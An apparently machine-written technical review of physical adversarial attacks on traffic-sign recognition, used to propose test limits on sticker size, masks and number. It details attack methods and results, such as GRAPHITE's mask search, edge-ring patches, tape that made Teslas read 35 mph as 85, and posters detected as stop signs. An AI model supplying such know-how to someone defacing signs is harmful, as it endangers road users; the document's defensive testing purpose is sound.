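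Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also use patches of 300 by 300 pixels, on images of 416 by 416. The program shrinks the patch to a fixed proportion of each object before placing it, so the ratio of these areas (52%) doesn't show how much of the image the patch covers. The paper gives neither that proportion nor the size of the printed patches in centimetres. The physical tests used vehicles and people instead of signs. For these reasons, the study can't support a size limit for stickers on signs.

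It is still useful evidence on transfer. The team optimised one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each during the search so that neither dominated. They then tested the patch on SSD, which the search had not used. They scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed objects and false detections. On a standard set of everyday photographs, SSD scored 52.1 with plain white patches on the objects and 32.1 with the adversarial ones. The white patches show how much of the drop in mAP comes from covering part of the object, and any test of large stickers needs the same comparison.

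### What REAP found at three sizes

REAP is the largest test of patches sized in inches on photographs of real signs. Hingun and colleagues labelled 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. They marked reference points on each sign's outline, which a program uses to tilt and scale a patch to match the sign. They also estimated the light on each sign by comparing its pixel values with those of a clean drawing, and adjusted the patch's contrast and brightness accordingly. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with the program's output.

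They attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF, and DINO. The attacker had white-box access and designed one pattern per sign type from five photographs that were not in the test. The next table gives the percentage of signs each detector missed, for ordinary detectors and for adversarially trained ones, which learned from correctly labelled signs with patches on them. The shares in brackets are for a 36-inch stop sign.

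| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adv. trained | YOLOF, adv. trained | DINO, adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 in (9.3%) | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 in (18.6%) | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two 10 × 20 in (37.3%) | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

Hingun's team concluded that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. The smallest patch raised the ordinary detectors' miss rates by 11 to 18 percentage points, while attacks in simpler digital tests often succeed nearly every time. But that patch still more than tripled Faster R-CNN's miss rate, from 4.3% to 15.4%.

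Patch size partly explains why REAP's results differ from earlier work. REAP's largest patch made the ordinary detectors miss between half and three quarters of the signs. Hingun's team notes that the stickers Eykholt's group used in its 2018 attack on YOLO v2 were close to that size. At similar sizes, the two studies' results are not far apart. Hingun's team adds that even a 10-inch patch would draw attention, though people often leave stickers in place after noticing them.

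The last step in the table doubles the area but also divides it between two separate patches, so the results can't show which change had more effect. This "large patch" consists of two 10 by 20 inch patches with a total area of 400 square inches, which is 92% of the area of the smallest rectangular sign in the benchmark.

#### The same patch on different signs

A simpler version of the benchmark groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size, and Hingun and colleagues report the attack success rate for each type. Their patch was always 10 inches square, so the share of the sign it covered depended on the sign's size. The shares below are calculated from the sign dimensions they assigned.

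| Sign type | Patch's share of the face | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23.1% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| Medium rectangle | 9.3% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 41.4% |
| Large rectangle | 5.8% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Octagon | 9.3% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Upside-down triangle | 9.9% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Among rectangular signs, attacks succeed steadily less often as the patch covers a smaller share of the sign's face. Some of this decline may come from how the benchmark counts errors. It treats the three sizes of rectangle as different types, so a detector that reports a small rectangle as a medium one counts as fooled. The assumed standard sizes may also be wrong for some of the photographed signs.

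Signs with similar shares of their face covered can still have very different failure rates. The medium rectangle, the octagon and the upside-down triangle all have between 9% and 10% covered, yet DINO failed on 41.4% of the medium rectangles and about 2% of the other two shapes. Few other signs share the outlines of the octagon and the upside-down triangle, which may help DINO recognize them. A size limit based on stop signs may therefore be too generous for speed limit signs, so testers have to check each sign type separately.

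#### Drawings of signs and photographs of signs

Many earlier studies tested patches on a clean drawing of a sign pasted into a photograph. Hingun's team repeated its own attacks this way, again with the 11-type version. With the 10-inch patch, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 73.1% of drawings and 39.2% of real signs. The rates were 88.6% and 38.9% for YOLOF, and 56.9% and 28.0% for DINO. For stop signs alone, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 97.5% of drawings and 27.7% of real signs. The gap narrowed as the patch grew, because success on the drawings was already close to 100%.

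The patch size needed to succeed at least half of the time is smaller on drawings than on real signs. On drawings, 10 by 10 inches is enough against all three detectors. On real signs, the threshold is between 10 by 10 and 10 by 20 inches for Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, and between one and two 10 by 20 inch patches for DINO. Adjusting the results from drawings by a constant factor would not correct them, since the sign types that were most vulnerable as drawings were often not the most vulnerable in photographs. Changing the range of rotation used to design the patch also moved success rates on drawings by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

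Lighting accounts for much of the gap. With the 10-inch patch in place, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 53.2 when the program matched both the perspective and the light. It fell to 49.9 when the program shifted and scaled the patch without tilting it, and to 39.3 when the program did not adjust for the light. The corresponding scores for YOLOF were 47.4, 46.0 and 30.6. A patch drawn at full brightness on a shaded sign stands out more than a printed sticker could.

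This seems to conflict with Yuan and Zhang's finding that geometry matters far more than blur or camera noise, but they changed the views used to design a patch, whereas Hingun's team changed how the finished patch appeared in the test images. When they instead added random colour changes and noise to the design stage, the detectors' miss rates moved by at most 1.1 points.

#### Adversarial training, and what came later

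Adversarial training nearly cancelled the effect of the 10-inch patch (see the table of missed signs). It gave less protection against the largest patches, where the trained YOLOF still missed 57.7% of signs. The team reports that the training lowered mAP on clean images by about 5 points, but in their results for the full benchmark, none of the three detectors lost any.

After training, DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with a patch. The team suspects that it had overfitted to the patches it saw in training. They also covered the signs completely with a 50-inch patch. In the version with 11 sign types, five of the six detectors then failed on more than 99% of the signs, but the trained DINO failed on only 66%, apparently because it had learned to recognise many signs by their outline alone. On the full benchmark, which has 100 sign types and where outlines are less informative,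 it failed on 78%.

These results date from 2022, and from August 2023 for the 100-type version. The two attack methods date from 2018, and the team says they may be far from the best possible. Later work supports some of the conclusions and weakens others. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends testing new attacks on more kinds of model, including general-purpose classifiers that are harder to fool. This fits the view that the early success rates were partly due to weak targets. The low transfer rates that Wang's team measured on production cars in 2024 also fit this view.

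By contrast, *RED* (2024), which proposes redesigned road signs, shows that patches of 10% cut the accuracy of undefended sign classifiers from 99% to 5% on one dataset and 15% on another. A classifier receives a crop in which the sign is large and centred, whereas REAP's detectors had to find the sign in a street scene. A patch size that is tolerable for one kind of system may therefore be far too large for the other.

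### Two bars on a speed limit sign

In a physical test from August 2026, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé used a patch about as large, relative to the sign, as REAP's middle one. As described in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they designed two horizontal bars with RP2, printed them on paper and stuck them to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed the sign from 76, 203, 292 and 458 centimetres and ran two convolutional and two transformer classifiers on each picture.

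Each classifier was trained twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a new method. The new method also pulled the network's internal representation of each sign towards a written description of it, such as "red sign with white bar". The finished classifier doesn't use the text, and neither version was trained on adversarial patches. The four classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the new method.

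The 16 cases per method come from only four viewing distances, and all four classifiers were tested on the same picture at each distance. Even if the cases were independent, two equally good methods would differ by this much about 7% of the time. The larger digital tests in the same paper suggest a smaller benefit. Against RP2 patches on two sign datasets, the method raised accuracy by 1.9 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 37.5 points in the physical test.

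The ordinary classifiers' 10 failures in 16 are more relevant to setting a size limit, because they show that bars covering 19% of a sign can defeat current architectures. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed the patches on other models, so the attack did not even have access to these classifiers. However, the distances were very short. A car at 25 mph covers the last 458 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, and it should have read the sign before that point. The experiment also had no blank bars for comparison, so some of the failures may simply be due to covering a fifth of the sign.

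The paper states the share but not the sign's dimensions, so anyone repeating the test would have to guess them. On the smallest speed limit sign in FHWA's manual, 19% is 82 square inches, less than a sheet of A4 paper. On the largest, it is 547 square inches, more than five sheets.

### How success grows with size

Larger patches generally succeed more often, but the increase is rarely even. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested an attack on models that control robots. The success rate was modest when the patch covered 1% of the camera image or less, but it reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. Repeated runs differed most for patches covering 2% to 3% of the image, where the success rate was rising fastest.

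Those percentages don't apply to signs. For a 10-inch sticker to fill 2% of a REAP frame, a 36-inch stop sign would have to appear about 900 pixels wide, more than half the height of the frame. The shape of the curve is more likely to apply. If a limit falls on the steep part, a small change in sticker size or a slightly different run of the attack program can decide whether the system passes. Testing at two or three sizes around the limit would reveal this.

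Beyond some point, making a patch larger adds little to its effect. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested printed patches outdoors, under a traffic light. They were 45, 60 and 75 centimetres wide, or 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the width of the light. The smallest stopped hiding the red light as the camera moved away. The 60 and 75 centimetre patches worked about equally well at every distance, although the larger had 56% more area. Similarly, in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which tested patches on general photographs, the success rate rose with every increase in patch size from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels, but it was already close to 100% at 64 by 64.

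Small patches can cause errors in many images if the attacker chooses the position carefully. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) moved fixed patches across general photographs and counted the share of images in which at least one position caused an error. Enlarging the patch from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50 raised this share from 69% to 84% for one pattern and from 71% to 94% for another. That is an increase of only 15 to 23 percentage points for 25 times the area. A size limit based on tests at a single position may therefore be too high.

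Raising the maximum sticker size can't improve a classifier's worst-case accuracy, because every sticker that was allowed before is still allowed. Published results sometimes show accuracy rising, though. In *RED*, one undefended classifier was right 5% of the time under a 10% patch and 10% of the time under a 30% patch. The search probably found a poor pattern at the larger size. A tester who sees this should run the search again, and should count the most effective sticker found at any smaller size as a result for the larger limit too.

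### Choosing between a fraction and a length

A limit stated as a fraction of the sign's face can apply to signs of different sizes. A sticker covering 10% of a 48-inch stop sign looks the same from 16 metres as one covering 10% of a 30-inch sign from 10 metres, if the patterns match. The fraction is the natural measure for a classifier that receives cropped signs.

A limit set as a fraction of the sign's area carries over to another sign size only if the test distances change as well. A test from 5 to 30 metres on a 30-inch sign corresponds to one from 8 to 48 metres on a 48-inch sign. A fraction can also allow stickers that few people would carry around. For example, 10% of a freeway speed limit sign is a square 17 inches (43 cm) on each side. On small signs, a fraction can exclude ordinary stickers. A single A4 sheet covers 13% of a 30-inch stop sign, so a system can meet a 10% limit without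 being tested against the largest sticker that most home printers can produce.

An absolute size limit better reflects what a person can print, carry and stick. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used this kind of limit in a physical test, with a patch printed on one A4 sheet and attached to a pedestrian's chest. As a car approached from 4 metres away, one detector missed the person for more than two consecutive seconds. With a blank sheet in the same place, it detected the person reliably.

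Hingun and colleagues prefer inches for a similar reason. They argue that a rule such as "each patch covers 10% of the sign" is less realistic because signs vary so much in size. But their results by sign type show that, with a fixed 10-inch patch, the average success rate depends heavily on how many small signs the test set contains. Two testers using the same limit and detector could get different results because one had more photographs of rural roads.

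Only an absolute size limit works for false signs. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a simulated car stopped for a printed pattern it detected as a stop sign, but only when the pattern was about as large as a real stop sign. The pattern had no effect when it was on a normal-sized pedestrian's T-shirt, so the researchers split it between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's point of view.

If a requirement covers one sign in one size, such as the 30-inch stop sign, it can limit the sticker either by percentage of the sign face or by area, because each can be calculated from the other. Printing both still helps, because a reader who divides by the wrong area will notice that the numbers don't match. A requirement that covers several sizes needs to set both limits and state whether a sticker must satisfy both or only one. For example, if the limits are 10% of the face and 100 square inches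 (645 cm²), the largest sticker that satisfies both is 75 square inches on a 30-inch stop sign and 100 on a 48-inch sign. If satisfying either is enough, those figures rise to 100 and 191, so the system has to withstand a sticker nearly twice as large on the 48-inch sign.

The requirement should also define what the tester measures. A sensible rule is to count the whole piece of material on the sign, including any blank margin around the pattern, because the margin also hides part of the sign. A small error in length causes a larger percentage error in area. If a tester measures each side of an 8.6-inch square an eighth of an inch (3 mm) too short, the calculated area is 3% too low, and a sticker covering 10.3% of the face passes as one covering 10%.

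## Draw the permitted placement area

A sticker that has no effect in one place on a sign may defeat the system in another. A requirement therefore needs to define a mask of the permitted area as well as a size limit, precisely enough that two testers would draw the same mask.

### Fix the mask to the sign

The easiest way to make a mask repeatable is to define it in sign coordinates, which are distances measured on the sign. For a 30-inch stop sign, the origin can be the centre, with x running to the right and y running up, both in inches. The face is every point where |x| and |y| are at most 15 and |x| + |y| is at most 21.2. A mask could be the rectangle with x between −4.5 and 4.5 and y between −14 and −6, which lies below the letters and covers 72 square inches, or 9.7% of the face. A tester can check the mask on a real sign with a plastic sheet that has a window cut in the same place.

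In a photograph, a program has to work out where each point of the sign appears. Because the sign is flat, a perspective transform can do this. It sends the point (x, y) on the sign to the pixel (u, v):

u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The letters a to h are eight numbers that depend on the camera and its position. Each point that the program can locate both on the sign and in the photograph gives two equations, so four points are enough to calculate all eight. Hingun and colleagues use four corners for most straight-edged signs and the ends of the long and short axes for round ones. A triangle has only three corners, so for triangular signs they use a simpler transform in which g and h are zero. This transform keeps parallel lines parallel, so it doesn't reproduce how the nearer side of a sign looks larger. In their photographs of 44 real patches, the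 full transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than only shifting and scaling the patch.

A mask drawn in sign coordinates, unlike one drawn in image pixels, covers the same part of the sign at every distance and angle. If the crop shifts by a tenth of the sign's width, an exclusion zone drawn in pixels to cover the letters will be off by three inches on a 30-inch sign.

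### Five masks to choose from

The areas in this table are for a 30-inch stop sign, assuming the word STOP fits in a box 24 inches wide and 10 inches high.

| Mask | Permitted area on the face | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 746 sq in (100%) | Patterns off the sign |
| Face without the legend | 506 sq in (68%) | Marks on or between the letters |
| Border only | 73 sq in (10%) | Everything inside the border |
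| Fixed rectangles | 72 sq in (10%) for the one above | Every other position |
| Surfaces beside the sign | None | Stickers on the sign itself |

A system that passes a test with stickers confined to fixed rectangles may still fail when they can go anywhere on the sign's face, because the whole face allows many more possible stickers. Fixed rectangles are popular in research because they are easy to reproduce, but they can make a system look much safer than it is.

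### How much a preset position can hide

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) measured this effect in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, using 32-by-32-pixel pictures of German traffic signs. The attacker had white-box access, designed a new patch for each picture, and could replace an 8-by-8-pixel square anywhere outside the central 10 by 10 pixels. One version of the attack always put the square 3 pixels from the top and left edges, and another placed it at random. The strongest version started from a random position, tried moving the square 2 pixels in each direction in every round, and kept the move that did the most damage.

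The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier got wrong under attack. Without a patch, each got less than 3% wrong.

| Classifier's training | Fixed position | Random positions | Optimised positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Patches at the fixed position | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Patches at random positions | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Patches at optimised positions | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

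A tester who tried only the fixed position would conclude that the ordinary classifier withstands most patches, when it withstands almost none. The second row is more worrying for anyone writing a requirement, because a manufacturer that knew the preset position could train for it, score 97% in the test, and still sell a classifier that fails on 94% of pictures when the patch moves. Hingun's team trained its detectors with patches at random positions to avoid this kind of overfitting.

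The fixed position was unusually weak, though, because on a round sign that fills four fifths of the picture's width, about half of that square would lie off the sign. A rectangle in the middle of the red field would probably understate the threat by less. The "random" attack was also stronger than a single random placement, because Rao and colleagues made 33 attempts per picture, in effect searching up to 33 positions, and counted the worst result.

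### Let the algorithm draw the mask

RP2 searches for weak regions too, but a person has to draw the mask partway through. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, automate that step by searching for the mask M and the pattern δ together:

minimise λ × size(M) − TR(M, δ)

The size is the number of pixels inside the mask. TR stands for transform-robustness, the share of randomly sampled views in which the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The weight λ determines how much robustness the program will give up for a smaller mask. Suppose λ is 1 and the program measures size as a share of the image. Removing a square that covers 1.6% of the image is then worthwhile if robustness falls from 80% to 79%, but not if it falls to 77%.

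Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best mask of a given size is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. GRAPHITE therefore uses shortcuts, and a smaller mask than the one it finds may exist. In the main version, the attacker sees only the model's final answer for each picture. The program works as follows:

1. It lays a picture of the target sign over the whole of the real sign, so the mask starts as the full face.
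2. It divides the overlay into overlapping squares of 4 by 4 pixels, on a grid of 32 by 32. It cuts out one square at a time and measures how far the robustness falls over 100 sampled views.
3. It removes the squares with the least impact in bulk, as long as the robustness stays at 85% or more. It then tries the remaining squares one by one, removing a square if this improves the objective and the robustness stays above 65%.
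4. It adjusts the colours inside the finished mask to raise the robustness again.

If a 30-inch stop sign fills the picture, each of these squares is 3.75 inches wide. The team chose squares because scattered single pixels would be hard to turn into stickers, and because removing one pixel rarely changes the model's answer. Removing the squares in random order made the final masks only 3% larger on average and halved the number of queries the attack needed.

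#### Results on 1,806 pairs of signs

The team attacked a classifier for 43 types of sign and tried to make it misread each type as each of the other 42, a total of 1,806 pairs. On average, the mask covered 16.63% of the image, the robustness was 77.8%, and the attack needed about 126,000 queries. A manufacturer or someone with a copy of the software could realistically run that many queries, but someone testing stickers in front of a parked car hardly could.

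The 16.63% average mask size is a poor guide to how large a sticker has to be, because it combines masks that cover part of a sign with masks that replace its whole face. For stop signs, the mask averaged 116 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. If the sign fills the picture, that is 13.7% of its face, or about 102 square inches on a 30-inch sign. Triangular signs were much harder to attack, partly because the picture of the target sign doesn't fit inside a triangle. Feng and colleagues give individual results for ten types of sign, three of them triangular. In 14 of the 27 pairs that start from a triangular sign, the program removed nothing from the mask, so the "sticker" still covered the whole face. Some of those attacks never worked, while others succeeded in up to 84% of views.

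The program can also stop at a maximum mask size, which turns the penalty into a hard limit. When the team tried maximums from 2% to 20% of the image, robustness increased with the permitted size.

For the field tests, the team printed two sets of stickers for a 30-inch stop sign, one to make the classifier report a 30 km/h speed limit and the other a pedestrian sign. The sets covered about 10% and 12% of the face, by the same conversion as before. The team took 210 photographs of each from 14 positions, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away, outdoors and under two kinds of indoor light. The stickers produced the intended reading in 95.7% and 94.3% of the photographs, and in 97.5% and 82.1% of the frames sampled from videos filmed in an approaching car. A third set, aimed at "Turn Left Ahead", failed in every outdoor photograph, which the team attributes to the printed blue and to sunlight.

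These stickers came close to a 10% size limit, on a sign the same size as the one in the running example. However, the classifier was the small network that Eykholt's team had used. The stickers also did not have to fool the detector, because a separate one found and cropped the sign in most of the pictures.

#### Chosen masks against preset squares

Feng and colleagues also built a white-box version of GRAPHITE and compared it with an attack that uses preset squares. The squares covered 6.88% of the image, and the attacker tried them in the centre and in all four corners. The team counted an attack as successful if the model gave the chosen wrong answer in more than 80% of the sampled views. GRAPHITE succeeded on 84 of 90 pairs of signs, and the preset squares on 4.

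GRAPHITE's successful masks were slightly smaller on average (6.35%), so size doesn't explain the difference. GRAPHITE also ran the model less than half as often. But it could choose both the position and the shape of the mask, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. As in Rao's experiment, squares in the corners of an image may lie partly off the sign. Still, a tester who used only the preset squares would have found 4 of at least 84 successful attacks.

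#### The result against PatchGuard

PatchGuard is a defence with provable guarantees against patches of limited size. Each part of its network takes input from only a small region of the image, so a single patch can affect only a few parts. Those parts have to produce unusually large values to change the network's output, and PatchGuard removes such values. GRAPHITE spreads its pattern over several places, so it affects many parts at once.

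Feng and colleagues tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, not traffic signs. Across 50 random pairs, the attack reached an average robustness of 72.5% with masks covering 16.5% of the image. For 17 pairs, the mask covered less than 10%, and in one example it covered only 10 pixels. The attack shows that a proof for a single patch guarantees little if the real mask permits scattered patches, but it doesn't refute the proof, because PatchGuard's designers mainly considered one patch in one place.

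### Leave the legend clear

An obvious compromise is to exclude the legend from the mask, so that people can still read the sign and the correct answer is clear. This would also seem to leave a sticker little room to do harm. Ji and colleagues tested this idea with an edge-patch attack, published in December 2025, that keeps the pattern to a narrow ring around the sign.

The attack finds the ring with Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines objects in photographs. The program sometimes outlines the digits or symbols inside a sign too, so Ji's team keeps only the largest outer outline and fills it in. The attack then takes the band between a slightly smaller and a slightly larger copy of this shape. The band is 4% as wide as the picture's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in a 128-by-128 picture, and covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A second network then generates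 a pattern for the band, with penalties for colours and textures that differ from the sign's.

Ji and colleagues trained four classifiers on Chinese traffic signs, and each classified at least 96.8% of clean test pictures correctly. They then attacked the classifiers with white-box access, counting any wrong answer as a success. Over 100 rounds of training, the highest success rates were 80.1% for ResNet50, 84.1% for GTSRB-CNN, 89.2% for ResNet18 and 92.0% for MobileNet. Wider bands worked better. Patterns designed on one classifier also fooled others up to 74% of the time, but few patterns designed on the other three classifiers fooled GTSRB-CNN.

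The team then printed whole signs with their altered edges on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. If the printed sign was about as wide as the sheet, this is like viewing a 30-inch sign from roughly 2 to 6 metres. The prints fooled GTSRB-CNN, the classifier used to design them, in 78.3% of photographs and the other three classifiers in 43% to 52%.

Leaving the legend clear is not enough to protect classifiers that receive cropped pictures. The evidence is weaker for complete sign-reading systems, because Ji and colleagues did not test a detector. They also report no comparison with a plain band, so hiding the edge may explain some of the errors. The program expands the outline as well as shrinking it, so part of the band may lie just outside the sign, where a sticker cannot attach. A tester who wants a border-only mask should define it inward from the edge.

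### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

The best-known test on a production car altered the legend itself. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of work on camera systems from Mobileye, a large supplier to carmakers. McAfee's researchers first designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier, which withstood stickers in random locations but failed when four were in particular places. When they showed two 2016 Teslas a 35 mph sign with those four stickers, the cars' displays reported 85 mph.

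The team removed the stickers one at a time to see when the effect would stop. It persisted even with only a piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, extending the middle bar of the 3. One of the cars also began to accelerate towards 85 mph when the driver switched on its cruise control in a particular way, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee reports that a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake, though its testing of that car was very limited. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that people were unlikely to use the trick before cars became fully autonomous.

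The usual limits on stickers would all allow this tape. If it was three quarters of an inch wide, as electrical tape often is, it covered 1.5 square inches, or 0.2% of a 24 by 30 inch sign. It was a single rectangle in one printable colour, without fine detail. Only the mask can exclude it. To keep out marks of this kind, the exclusion zone has to be a box around the whole number, including the gaps inside and between the digits. A mask that follows only the outline of the digits would still allow the tape, because the tape extended the 3 onto the white background.

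Whether a requirement should exclude such marks is disputed. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports Mobileye's reply that human drivers can be fooled as well. This supports excluding the marks, because the admissible set is supposed to contain changes that preserve the sign's content, and turning a 3 into an 8 does not. If a person reads 85, a camera that reads 85 has worked correctly, and a tester has no agreed correct answer to mark it against. Carmakers can deal with the problem in other ways, such as comparing the sign with a map of speed limits, as some were starting to do in 2020.

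The case for including them is that they may not fool people and cameras equally. According to McAfee, many people who saw the altered sign did not realise that anyone had changed it. A driver on a street with a 35 mph limit also knows that 85 is absurd, whatever the digit looks like. The mark takes seconds to make and requires no computer, so vandals are more likely to use it than an optimised pattern. If the test excluded it, a car could pass and still accelerate to 85 mph because of a piece of tape.

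McAfee's observation doesn't settle the matter, because someone who doesn't notice the tape could still read either number. Someone would have to show drivers the altered sign for a second or two and ask what the limit is. If nearly all of them answered 35, the tape would belong in the admissible set by the same rule as any other sticker. Without such a study, it is more practical to keep the legend's box out of the mask and test a short list of altered signs separately. The sticker test then has clear correct answers, and the separate test can require the whole car, including its map, to respond sensibly.

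### Patterns beside the sign

A mask that covers the sign's whole face still excludes the area around the sign. When Feng and colleagues let GRAPHITE use the background of the picture too, average robustness rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, while the mask shrank from 16.6% to 14.4% of the image. An attacker could use some of that background by fixing a board to the same post.

Sign coordinates can describe such a board if it is in the same plane as the sign. The mask continues past the sign's edge, for example down to y = −40, and the same perspective transform applies. Sign coordinates don't work for a poster on a wall 2 metres behind the sign, because the poster shifts relative to the sign as the viewing angle changes. Between head-on and 30 degrees, it shifts by 2 × tan 30°, or about 1.15 metres, which is more than the width of a 30-inch sign, so no fixed mask would stay on the poster.

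Some adversarial patterns work without a real sign nearby. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors report as traffic signs, though they look more like street art or advertisements. The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Across all conditions, the detector used to design them reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The rate for false stop signs was 85.4% in sunshine but 47.8% at night, while the rate for false 5 km/h signs stayed above 96% in all three kinds of light.

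The team also drove two production cars from different brands past the posters, ten times in each set-up, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. That is far above the 6.67% success rate that Wang and colleagues found for hiding attacks on commercial cars. Different methods and cars account for some of the gap, but one would expect false signs to succeed more often than hiding attacks against systems that store a sign after detecting it once.

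DiffSign also provides some evidence on how much the legend matters. Ma and colleagues generated false stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. Without the text, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, but only 19% of people's answers identified one. Without the usual shape, the figures were 62% for the detector and 35% for people. People therefore seem to rely on the word more than the detector does, which may help to explain why patterns at the edge of a sign can work while the legend stays clear. The team used only three images for each missing feature, all optimised to fool a detector, so the exact percentages mean little. They suggest training systems to give more weight to the text. If that works, keeping stickers off the legend would give more protection.

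A requirement limited to the sign's face doesn't test for any of this, and its title should make that clear, for example by referring to "stickers on existing signs". False signs need a separate test. Whoever writes it could fix the poster's size and its distance from the lane, but would also have to limit how closely it may resemble a real sign. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether their images contained a real sign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. If the test allowed posters that up to a quarter of people take for a real sign, it would include DiffSign, but a limit of a tenth would exclude it.

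## Set the number and shape of stickers

A limit of 75 square inches (484 cm²), about 10% of a 30-inch stop sign, allows one large sticker or several small ones. The table shows this area divided into equal squares. The last column is based on an assumed 100 possible positions for each sticker and does not account for overlaps.

| Stickers | Side of each | Area of each | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|---|
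| 1 | 8.7 in (22 cm) | 75 sq in | 100 |
| 2 | 6.1 in (16 cm) | 37.5 sq in | 4,950 |
| 4 | 4.3 in (11 cm) | 18.75 sq in | 3.9 million |

A single square sticker fits above or below the word STOP. Two stickers can go one on each side of the word, and four can go on separate parts of the red field. For the same total area, using more stickers lets an attacker cover more of a classifier's weak regions, but less of each one. Which effect is stronger depends on the system, so a limit on total area can't replace a limit on the number of stickers.

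A few stickers can hide a sign from a detector nearly as often as a poster covering the whole sign. In the 2018 attack on YOLO v2 by Eykholt and colleagues, two rectangular stickers hid a stop sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, compared with 85.6% and 72.5% for a full poster.

The limit should say "at most four stickers" rather than "four stickers". Four 4.3-inch squares placed edge to edge form the single 8.7-inch square, so an attacker with four stickers can always copy an attack that uses the larger one. If a test finds that four stickers do less harm than one, the search probably missed a stronger four-sticker attack.

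### What counts as one sticker

Testers also have to agree on how to count. These rules would work for the 30-inch sign, though the values are only examples:

1. Each connected piece of material is one sticker, including any blank margin.
2. Pieces less than 1 inch (25 mm) apart count as one sticker, with the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses them all.
3. No part of a sticker may be narrower than 2 inches (5 cm).
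4. All the stickers together may cover at most 75 square inches, and each one may cover at most a stated area.
5. Every sticker is a rectangle, at any angle.

The minimum gap depends on what the camera can resolve. In a close crop 32 pixels wide, a gap of less than about an inch mostly disappears. A sticker's size is measured by its enclosing rectangle because counting nearby pieces as one sticker would otherwise help the attacker. For example, eighteen 2-inch squares in a 3 by 6 grid with 0.9-inch gaps would count as one sticker. The squares have a total area of only 72 square inches, but their enclosing rectangle is 129 square inches, which is too large.

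The minimum width excludes shapes such as the edge patch of Ji and colleagues, a ring that reaches every side of the sign. The ring is one connected piece, so it counts as one sticker. On a 30-inch stop sign, 75 square inches is enough for a ring about as wide as the white border, but a ring 2 inches wide would need 186 square inches. The minimum width also stops an attacker from joining two distant blocks with a thin strip and counting them as one sticker. But it excludes narrow tape like the piece in McAfee's test, so a requirement with a minimum width needs a separate test for strips.

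The total sticker area needs its own cap because "four stickers of 75 square inches" could mean 75 square inches altogether or 300, which is 40% of the sign's face. A lower cap on each sticker is optional. It suits a requirement about small labels, for example, but it excludes a single large block from the test, which in several experiments did more harm than the same area in pieces.

### Rectangles or free outlines

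A tester can check a rectangular sticker with a ruler. A free outline gives the attacker more choice, including a sticker cut into the shape of a digit or an arrow. If a requirement allows free outlines, measuring each sticker by its enclosing rectangle keeps the check simple but overstates the area of some shapes (by 27% for a disc).

Even among rectangles, a patch's proportions can affect how well a defence works. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that blanks out parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images for which provably no allowed patch causes an error. On ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, this was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle covering up to 1%.

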